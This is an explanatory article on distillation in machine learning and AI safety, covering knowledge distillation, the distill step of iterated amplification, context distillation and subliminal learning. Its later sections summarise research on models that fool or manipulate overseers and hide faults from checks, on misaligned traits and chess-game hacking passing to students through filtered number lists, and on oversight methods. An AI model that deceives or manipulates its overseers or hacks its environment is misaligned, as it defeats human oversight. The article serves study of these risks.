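# Distillation in AI safety: the distill step of IDA and knowledge distillation

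## The senses of the word and the method it usually names

Distillation, in writing about artificial intelligence, usually means training one AI model to copy the outputs of another. Companies do it mostly to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large, expensive one. People who work on AI safety also use the word in two other ways, so a phrase like "we need better distillation" can be about machine learning, about one particular safety proposal, or about good writing. The senses are:

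- Copying a model: training a network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another model or system (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and its full name is knowledge distillation.
- The distill step in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Paul Christiano's proposal for training capable models that still act as their overseers intend. In this step a fast model learns to imitate a slower overseer.
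- Explaining research: rewriting difficult work so that other people can understand it with less effort.

The third sense, explaining research, shares only the metaphor with the other two. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compared a research field to a mountain that each generation makes taller, so newcomers must climb further before they can contribute. They called the missing explanations "research debt" and the work of supplying them "research distillation". They argued that a good explanation often changes the idea itself and can take as much understanding as the discovery did. The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal founded to make explanations and interactive articles count as real publications. In July 2021 the editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They no longer believed that a journal changed how institutions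 regard unconventional work, and the volunteers, who had put more than 50 hours of help into some early articles, were burnt out. The volume index on ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* page stops at 2021.

The usage continued after the journal stopped publishing, on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. LessWrong's tag page *distillation and pedagogy* defines distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand, and quotes Olah at length. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the forum, adds that the writer should reorganise existing ideas into a new perspective. In practice, "a distillation" on LessWrong is a clear write-up of somebody else's work. So "a distillation of Christiano's proposal" is an essay about the proposal, separate from the proposal's distillation step, which is a training procedure.

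### Learning from another model's answers

In machine learning, a model is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs it on an example, calculates a "loss" that measures how far the output is from a target, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A network that classifies images produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

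The target is usually the correct label. If the picture shows a BMW, the target is 1 for "BMW" and 0 for every other label. In distillation, the target is instead the output of the teacher, a model that already does the task well, on the same picture. Training moves the student's output towards that target.

This detour makes sense because a company can train a model for months, but a model that serves millions of users has to answer quickly. The most accurate system is often an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, and running ten models for every request takes a lot of computation. In *Model compression*, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) had already avoided this by passing unlabelled data through an ensemble, collecting its scores, and training one small network on them. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana,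 2014), the small network had a thousand times fewer parameters and was often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana used the same method to train shallow networks (few layers) to copy deep ones (many layers). Their students matched the teacher's logits directly, by minimising the squared difference. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, a shallow network of about 12 million parameters had a phone error rate of 23.1% when it learned from the original labels. A shallow network of about that size reached 21.6% when it learned from an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. This was slightly better than the 21.9% of a deep network of similar size trained on the labels. The improvement is surprising because the teacher's scores are only an estimate of the true labels. Ba and Caruana concluded that a small network can represent the better solution, but that existing training methods fail to find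 it from the labels alone.

Hinton and colleagues acknowledged building on this work. They added an adjustable temperature, which makes matching logits a special case of a more general method, and a way to combine the teacher's answers with the true labels. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, credits them with the term "knowledge distillation" and considers their method similar in principle to the 2006 one. The term caught on. "Dark knowledge", a nickname for what the student receives, also caught on for a while, though KDnuggets' *Dark Knowledge Distilled from Neural Network* (2015) called it "a little creepy".

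### Soft targets and temperature

The probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer are called soft targets. Hinton and colleagues illustrate their value with a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Both answers are wrong, but the gap between their probabilities carries information about how the teacher generalises, which the label "BMW" alone lacks.

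The difficulty is that a confident teacher's wrong answers have probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. The remedy is to divide every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ gives more even probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for the three answers are 5, 2 and −1. At $T = 1$ their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 0.4. At $T = 5$, dividing the logits by 5 gives 1, 0.4 and −0.2, with exponentials 2.72, 1.49 and 0.82. In each case, dividing each exponential by their sum gives the probabilities.

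| Answer | Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 5 | 0.950 | 0.541 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.297 |
| Carrot | 0 | −1 | 0.002 | 0.163 |

The higher temperature reduces the contrast between truck and carrot from about 20 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, but it makes the wrong answers count for more in the loss. The loss is a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's, so each answer is weighted by the probability the teacher gives it. The weight of "carrot" rises from 0.002 at $T = 1$ to 0.163 at $T = 5$. The student now has to get the order and spacing of the wrong answers about right, and in doing so it learns which things resemble which.

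Where true labels are available, the best results came from adding them as a second part of the loss. With $H$ for cross-entropy, $y$ for the label and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the whole is:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\!\left(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\right) + \lambda\,H\!\left(y, q^{(1)}\right)$$

The soft part compares teacher and student at the same high temperature. The label part uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1, which the student also uses after training. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much smaller weight on the label part than on the soft part. A small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and the labels push its errors towards the correct answer.

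The factor $T^2$ keeps the two parts in proportion. If the student's logits are $z_i$ and the teacher's $v_i$, the pull of the soft part on each student logit (its gradient) is $\frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$. One factor of $1/T$ is visible there. A second hides in the bracket, because at high temperature both distributions flatten out and the difference between them shrinks as well. For $N$ possible answers, and logits that average zero, the gradient comes to roughly

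$$\frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

Without a correction, going from $T = 5$ to $T = 10$ would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter, so changing the temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels. Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels this effect. Matching logits is a special case because the same expression is, up to a constant, the gradient of the squared difference between the two sets of logits, which is what Ba and Caruana minimised.

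Very high temperatures are not always best, though. They train the student to match even the teacher's most negative logits, which ordinary training barely constrains and which may be mostly noise. At lower temperatures, these logits have little effect on the student's training.

### The experiments of 2015

Hinton and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. It was trained with strong regularisation (measures against memorising the examples) and on images shifted by up to two pixels. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on its own, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors was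 trained without regularisation. Still, the distilled network picked up some of what the large network had learned from the shifted images, without being trained on any itself.

The most striking result came from leaving out all the 3s. The student never saw a 3 during distillation, and its only information about 3s was the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. It made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these came from the bias for "3" (a constant that the network adds to that answer's score), which was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best score on the test set, so 98.6% slightly overstates how well the correction works. In a harsher version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction,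 so two digits were enough to convey a good part of what the teacher knew about the other eight. This matters for safety because an unwanted trait might also pass to a student whose training examples don't contain it.

The speech experiment used a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android voice search as its baseline. This baseline had about 85 million parameters, was trained on 2,000 hours of English speech, and classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. An ensemble of ten such networks reached 61.1% and a single distilled network reached 60.8%, so the distilled network retained more than 80% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of the computation at run time. The rate of wrongly transcribed words improved much less, from 10.9% to 10.7%, for both the ensemble and the distilled network.

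### Distillation of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Each position is a classification problem like the BMW picture, with perhaps a hundred thousand possible answers instead of three, so soft targets work the same way. The student reads the same preceding text as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of small Google models, gives the simplest form of the loss, which is the cross-entropy described above at every position, with no temperature and no separate term for the true next token.

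Storage is the practical obstacle, because the teacher produces a number for every entry in its vocabulary at each token of training text. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which models of "Flash" size and below learn from a sparse version of the teacher's distribution that keeps only *k* entries per position. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) kept only the teacher's most probable tokens, down to 0.01% of the vocabulary, or 15 tokens for a vocabulary of 150,000. Students from the Qwen3 family (open models from Alibaba) showed no loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Nemotron Nano students maintained their performance at 0.1%, but below that they failed to produce the marker that ends their reasoning.

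This is slightly at odds with the 2015 argument that much of the knowledge lies in tiny probabilities. That is probably partly because the 15 most likely tokens already include the plausible wrong ones (the garbage trucks) and leave out only the implausible ones (the carrots). But Ghita and Desai also found that with fewer tokens, the students matched the teacher's full distribution less closely, even where their test scores stayed flat.

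A better teacher does not always make a better student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe scaling experiments from 2025 in which stronger teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, after which the student got worse.

Distillation on sampled text needs none of these probabilities. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary human text, treating each token the teacher sampled as the only right answer at its position. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this "hard distillation", in contrast to "soft distillation" from logits, and notes that many commercial models do not reveal their logits to outside users. Anyone who can only query such a model has to work from its text, so the accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilled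 OpenAI's models concerns this form. Labs also distill their own models this way. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained six existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples.

A student trained only on samples of the teacher's text loses nothing in principle, given enough text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of its own experiments, points out that samples are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the objective is the same on average. But the student learns less from each example. With the earlier probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, a student with access to them receives all three numbers at once, while a student that sees only samples gets the first answer about 95 times in a hundred and would need several hundred samples of the same position to see the third even once. Real training text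 rarely repeats a position, so the student has to infer the teacher's preferences from many similar ones.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Both methods have a weakness when the training text comes from the teacher, because the student learns to continue the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it faces a situation its training did not cover, and it may drift further off with each token. Song and Zheng trace the problem to earlier work on imitation learning, which showed that a small error rate per step can, in the worst case, produce a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps.

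On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point in the answer. Training penalizes tokens that the teacher rates much less likely than the student did, rewards tokens that the teacher rates more likely, and adjusts the student's parameters accordingly. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of one's own moves.

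The usual measure of disagreement changes as well. Matching soft targets minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to things the teacher might write. On-policy methods often use the reverse divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

which penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. A student large enough to copy the teacher perfectly would end up in the same place under either. A smaller one has to compromise. The forward version tends to make it cover everything the teacher does, somewhat blurrily, and the reverse version tends to make it do one of those things well.

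The teacher's score measures how likely a token is given the preceding text, not whether it is correct. Thinking Machines give the example of a small Qwen student that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning. A penalty on the sampled token also doesn't directly show the student what it should have written. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading feedback once the student's text has gone wrong.

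Even so, the method's savings in compute explain its popularity. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller models train first on text from the teachers and then on-policy, by matching the logits of a much larger Qwen3 model on their own answers. Thinking Machines quotes the report's results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first stage brought the student to 55.0%. From there, reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome of a whole attempt, raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised a student's score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than training on more teacher text would have taken, though it extrapolated the figure for that alternative and did not run it.

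By 2026 several labs were using on-policy distillation to merge models as well as to shrink them. They train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then have a single student learn from all of them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds versions of this in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, among others. The labs disagree about how much of the teacher's output the student needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using more than ten teachers and comparing the student's predictions with theirs over the full vocabulary, on the grounds that scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialists and scoring only the student's token, although its software could have handled the full distribution.

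The teacher need not be a separate or larger model either. In on-policy self-distillation, which Song and Zheng cover at length, the teacher is a version of the student given extra context, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student learns to do unaided what it could already do with that context, which is close to what a model learns in the distill step of IDA.

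## The distill step in iterated distillation and amplification

IDA starts from a trade-off between safety and ability. A model trained to imitate a competent person is unlikely to do much worse than that person, or much better. To get past human ability, the developer can instead reward the model for results and let it find its own methods. Safety then depends on the reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. A very capable model pursuing a slightly wrong goal could do great harm.

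Christiano proposed IDA as a way to build AI that exceeds human ability while training each model only to follow an overseer that people already have reason to trust. It is intended for tasks like managing the security of a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". One person can neither do them nor judge whether a model has done them well.

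### The loop

The proposal fits in one line, where $H$ is a person and $A$ is the current model:

$$A \leftarrow \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A))$$

The usual example is a personal assistant. $H$ first trains a model, A[0], to write emails and arrange meetings the way $H$ would. A[0] is no better at the job than $H$, but it is much faster and can run in many copies. $H$ then does the job with help from several copies. One looks for a meeting time, another chooses lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and $H$ combines their answers. This team is Amplify(H, A[0]). It makes better decisions than $H$ alone, but it is slower and uses more resources. The distill step trains a new model, A[1], to produce quickly what the team would have produced. $H$ then forms a team with copies of A[1], the next distill step trains A[2] to imitate that team, and the process repeats.

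Without the distill step, the number of calls would grow exponentially with the levels of delegation. Suppose $H$ splits each question among ten helpers, and each helper splits its part among ten more. One level of delegation takes 10 calls, two levels take 110, three take 1,110 and six take more than a million. With distillation, $H$ calls only ten copies of the latest model. A[1] has learned to do in one call what took one level of delegation, so $H$ with ten copies of A[1] does the work of two levels. A[3] does in one call what would otherwise take 1,110.

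Christiano compares this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. The program then improves on these probabilities with 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's, which makes the next search stronger. The search is the amplification and the training is the distillation. Since the network learns the search's whole distribution over moves, it is training on what Hinton and colleagues call a soft target.

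The analogy with AlphaGo Zero is imperfect because IDA has no external measure of success. AlphaGo Zero trains on the actual outcome of each game of Go, whereas in IDA a good answer is defined only by how $H$ splits up questions and combines the replies.

### The condition on the step

Given an aligned overseer, the distill step must produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without introducing optimisation for aims the overseer lacks or losing anything important that the overseer values. An assistant would fail this condition if it copied $H$'s scheduling but lost $H$'s discretion about medical appointments, or if it acquired the aim of writing whatever summary the client will praise. The model may be somewhat less able than its overseer, as long as it doesn't work against the overseer.

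There are two main ways to train the model, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses separately. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the same answers as the overseer. With perfect training, the end point is an enormous tree of people consulting other people, so people make every decision in it. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes answers, the overseer scores them, and training raises the score.

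Many people think the approval version is riskier because the student can raise its score by exploiting the overseer's mistakes, for example by giving an answer that is more persuasive than the overseer's own. An imitator gains nothing from such an answer. Hubinger argues that training for approval directly rewards fooling the human and may also teach the model to hide facts or obscure its internal workings. Training for approval also changes the end point, which now has approval-seeking models at every level of the tree.

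The approval version also has advantages. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so the student might find good answers that no person would have thought of. Imitation can also fail badly when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. *Against mimicry*, a post from Christiano's blog, gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The robot learning from them needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the person does.

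By several natural measures, the robot then imitates the person best by failing every time. Under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence that on-policy distillation uses, a robot that always fails scores $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3. A robot that ever stacks slowly has infinite divergence, because the person never does so. Christiano concluded that maximising some score was the sensible fallback, though he still wanted to repair direct imitation. He has also suggested a compromise, in which the student maximises approval but is penalised for moving too far from a model that imitates.

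People also disagree about whether imitation is safe. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator will probably contain a planner, whose goals may differ from the person's. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, including one from Christiano. Even if they are right, showing that it is safe to imitate humans is not enough for IDA, because after the first round the student imitates a team that consists mostly of models.

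### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles with known answers. In one, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. In another, it received a permutation of 64 items (a rule that sends each item to another) and had to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. The other three were evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and tracing a point to the labelled point in its tree.

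A hand-written algorithm served as $H$. It could split a question into easier ones, but solving the whole puzzle with it alone would have been inefficient. For example, to find where an item goes after 40 applications, it queried the model for where the item goes after 20, and then for where the resulting item goes after another 20. It could look up a single application directly.

The training ran as four processes at once:

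1. The algorithm answered sampled questions with the model's help, and the program recorded how it split them and combined the replies.
2. A second network learned to predict these decisions, so that the real $H$ would have less work to do.
3. The second network took over $H$'s role and answered many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model learned to give those final answers directly.

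The model began by answering at random. It first learned to answer the questions that $H$ could answer without help, and could then help $H$ with slightly harder ones. By the end it solved all five puzzles about as well as a network trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm, depending on the puzzle, because learning how to split a question is much easier than learning to solve it.

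OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the work as an idea in its very early stages, and the experiments left out most of what makes IDA difficult. No person took part, so the experiments are not evidence that people can split up real problems in this way. They also tested only whether distillation preserves competence. A small network that finds paths has no values to lose, and the researchers could check its answer to every puzzle against a correct one, but no such set of answers exists for alignment.

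### Can the step be made safe?

Some critics consider the distill step the hardest part of the proposal. Ordinary training selects a network for its outputs on the training examples and gives no assurance about what it will do on other inputs. A developer could restrict training to methods that people can trust, but a competitor without such restrictions would probably get a more capable model. One critic guessed that there was only a 5% chance that building an aligned IDA system would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. The worry is that a safe distill step may exist but be too slow for anyone to use.

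Christiano is more optimistic, though not by as much as one might expect. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at "perhaps as high as 50%", and he named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty. His hope rests on the overseer being smarter than the student, since the overseer is a whole team. Such an overseer could help in three ways:

- Adversarial training: an adversary searches for inputs that make the student behave catastrophically, the overseer recognises the failures, and the student trains on them. The adversary may miss some, however. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, the world will find failures that the developers didn't.
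- Verification: a mathematical proof shows that no input leads to bad behaviour. This needs a precise definition of "bad", which nobody has. A slow, trusted model of the overseer could stand in for the definition, but a proof might require consulting it far too often.
- Transparency: the overseer inspects the student's internal workings. Christiano argues that training makes a network intelligent only in the parts it uses during training, so a dangerous plan must rely on machinery that is already active on the training examples. But if developers keep discarding models with visible faults, they may end up with one whose faults they can't see.

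Hubinger compares checking the student at intervals with including the overseer's verdict in the training loss. Checks at intervals might come too late, after a deceptive model has started to hide. Training on the verdict might prevent deception from arising at all, but it might also teach the student merely to pass the overseer's checks. Christiano thought in 2018 that all of these approaches felt very difficult and that none had yet met a convincing deal-breaker.

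In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong has no real objection to the distill step itself. He thinks whether it works is more an empirical question than a theoretical one, and notes only that it might introduce small errors. His main objection to IDA is that alignment depends on the situation. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only filter. Each new model in IDA takes on larger tasks with more options than the one before, so a model that is a perfect copy on the old tasks could still be misaligned on the new ones.

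Armstrong also describes how a model could acquire a bad aim without any copying error. Suppose $H$ asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one of them offers a plan that $H$ likes. Distilling this process produces a model that is good at quickly finding plans $H$ will like. After a few more rounds, it might be extremely good at manipulating $H$. Accurate imitation doesn't prevent this, because the team being imitated already selects plans for $H$'s approval.

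### Errors over many rounds

Small errors matter more in IDA than in a single distillation, because each student helps to teach the next. If each round preserves 99% of what matters, and errors are independent and uncorrected, 20 rounds preserve $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Errors compounded mildly in the 2018 experiments. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it copied, and the team was a little less accurate on harder questions than the model was on easier ones, because the team needed several correct replies to produce one correct answer.

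But $H$ returns in every round and may notice mistakes. If $H$ could repair half of the accumulated damage each time, the remaining loss would level off at about 1%. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, argues that it is acceptable for distillation to damage alignment somewhat, so long as the next amplification can undo the damage. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network always loses something when it approximates the search, but the program still improves because the next search gains back more.

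Whether $H$ can undo a fault depends on the kind of fault. Contradictions are easy to handle. In the shortest-path puzzle, the algorithm checked that the proposed next point was adjacent, and it returned a question mark when the replies made no sense. Voting can reduce random errors. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among three copies errs only about 0.03% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a fault that all the copies share, and they have a lot in common because they are the same model. The worst faults affect $H$'s own judgement, such as a habit of writing misleading summaries, since $H$ relies on those summaries to find faults.

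### Context distillation, the case in between

Context distillation, a common training method, has the structure of a single distill step with no person involved. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and found that a long prompt got it to do this reasonably well. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite and accurate. But a prompt of that length takes up context space and computation every time someone uses the model.

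So they trained the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training, the loss is:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right)$$

The original model receives the text with the conversations in its prompt and predicts each next token. The copy receives only the text and is trained to match those predictions. This differs from training on the conversations themselves, because context distillation copies the effect of having them in the prompt. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list doesn't predict 64 when the list is absent from its prompt.

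The distilled model kept most of the prompt's effect. In the larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Human testers chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something.

Later work measured the losses more closely. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined context distillation with on-policy distillation, giving the prompt only to the teacher. In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned to play a simple grid game from a prompt full of tips. As an unintended side effect, the 2021 method reduced the model's score on a separate instruction-following test from 67.3% to 65.1%, while the on-policy method reduced it only to 67.1%.

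The students also often outperformed their teacher. On medical questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% without a prompt, 66.4% with one and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. The higher score is welcome in a medical test, but IDA requires the student to behave as the teacher would have, and a student that outperforms its teacher doesn't simply do that.

Context distillation is intermediate because the teacher is the same model with extra help. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) classes it as self-distillation for this reason. In IDA the extra help is a person and many more copies of the model, and the three methods compare as follows:

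| | Knowledge distillation | Context distillation | Distill step of IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A trained model or an ensemble | Usually the same model with a prompt | A person working with many copies of the current model |
| Reason for copying | The teacher is expensive to run | The prompt takes up space and computation | Each level of delegation multiplies the cost |
| What must survive | Performance on the task | The behaviour that the prompt produces | The overseer's behaviour and values, with no contrary aims added |
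| Is the student smaller? | Usually | Usually not | Not necessarily; it is faster because it answers in one call |
| What happens next | People use the student | People use the student | The student helps to make the next teacher |

In the imitation version of IDA, the training can be ordinary knowledge distillation, except that a person has no logits to match. The student would have to learn from the team's answers, or from the probabilities of a network that predicts the person, like the one in the 2018 experiments. A larger difference is that failures are harder to detect in IDA. A company that distills a model to save money can test whether the student's scores have dropped, but a student in IDA could pass every such test and still have lost the alignment that the method is meant to preserve.

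Developers can also use much the same loop solely to make a model more capable. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems, wrote down general lessons from its solutions without seeing the correct answers, and received the collected lessons as a prompt. This raised its score from 75.0% to 77.6%. Distilling the prompted model into a copy without the prompt raised the score to 79.7%. The collected lessons served as the amplification step, and no person reviewed them before the copy learned from them.

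## What a student takes over from its teacher

In IDA or in ordinary distillation, a student could match its teacher on every training example and still differ from it in ways that show up later. It could also pick up something from the teacher that nobody can find in the examples. Both happen, and which one does depends a good deal on the student's starting weights (its parameter values before distillation).

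### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the main experiment, researchers used a prompt to tell a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls. They had this model, the teacher, continue lists of numbers, and filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned (trained further) a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked this student about its favourite animal in many different ways. They did the same with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student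 mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. A student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers after training on number lists, even though the filter had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, a misaligned teacher wrote out reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers didn't.

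Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references that the filters might have missed, using AI classifiers and reading many examples themselves, and found nothing reliable. Better evidence that missed references don't explain the effect comes from changing the student's base model, the trained network that the researchers start from. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, which should also have picked up any readable message about owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

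### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce its core to a few lines of algebra. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and further training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training minimises half the squared difference, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

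$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The product of this step with $\Delta$ shows whether it leads towards the teacher:

$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whether the inputs are number lists, computer code or random noise. The product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs for those inputs.

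For example, take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output on number prompts is $a + b$. If the teacher's training raised $a$ by 1, its output on these prompts also rises by 1. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights equally, because both affect the output equally. This moves the student's $a$ closer to the teacher's, but also changes $b$ unnecessarily. If the teacher's training had instead raised $a$ by 1 and lowered $b$ by 1, the output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing.

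The argument fails for a student that starts from different parameters than the teacher did. Its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and its derivatives also differ, so the step that reduces the difference in outputs need not point along $\Delta$.

The effect can be large in small networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits without showing it a digit or the teacher's scores for any digit. Zhang and Chen used a teacher that had six spare outputs besides its ten digit scores. Their student matched only the spare outputs, on random noise, and became almost as good as the teacher at recognising digits. This goes further than the 2015 experiment with the missing 3s, where the student received the teacher's probability for "3".

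However, the theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands, and the approximation gets worse as the teacher moves away from the start. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students improved as the teacher moved further, then got worse. A student can also move towards its teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait. In another of their tests, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student trained only to match the teacher's scores on handwritten digits. A narrow, simple network acquired the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, while convolutional networks acquired almost none of it.

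### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

A love of owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. They steered a Qwen model (altered its internal activity) so that it cheated in a chess environment where the only way to win was to hack the game. Three students then trained on 100,000 of its number lists. The students hacked in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers hacked in at most 7.3%, so training on number lists did not by itself increase hacking. Each student played only 64 episodes, but all three hacked in at least half of them.

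These students had more to learn from than the owl students, which trained on sampled text, because they matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. For harder skills, this difference can determine whether the student learns the skill at all. In one test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have picked up from the internet. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student that matched its probabilities on unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. Those of a student that trained on the same text without the probabilities explained none.

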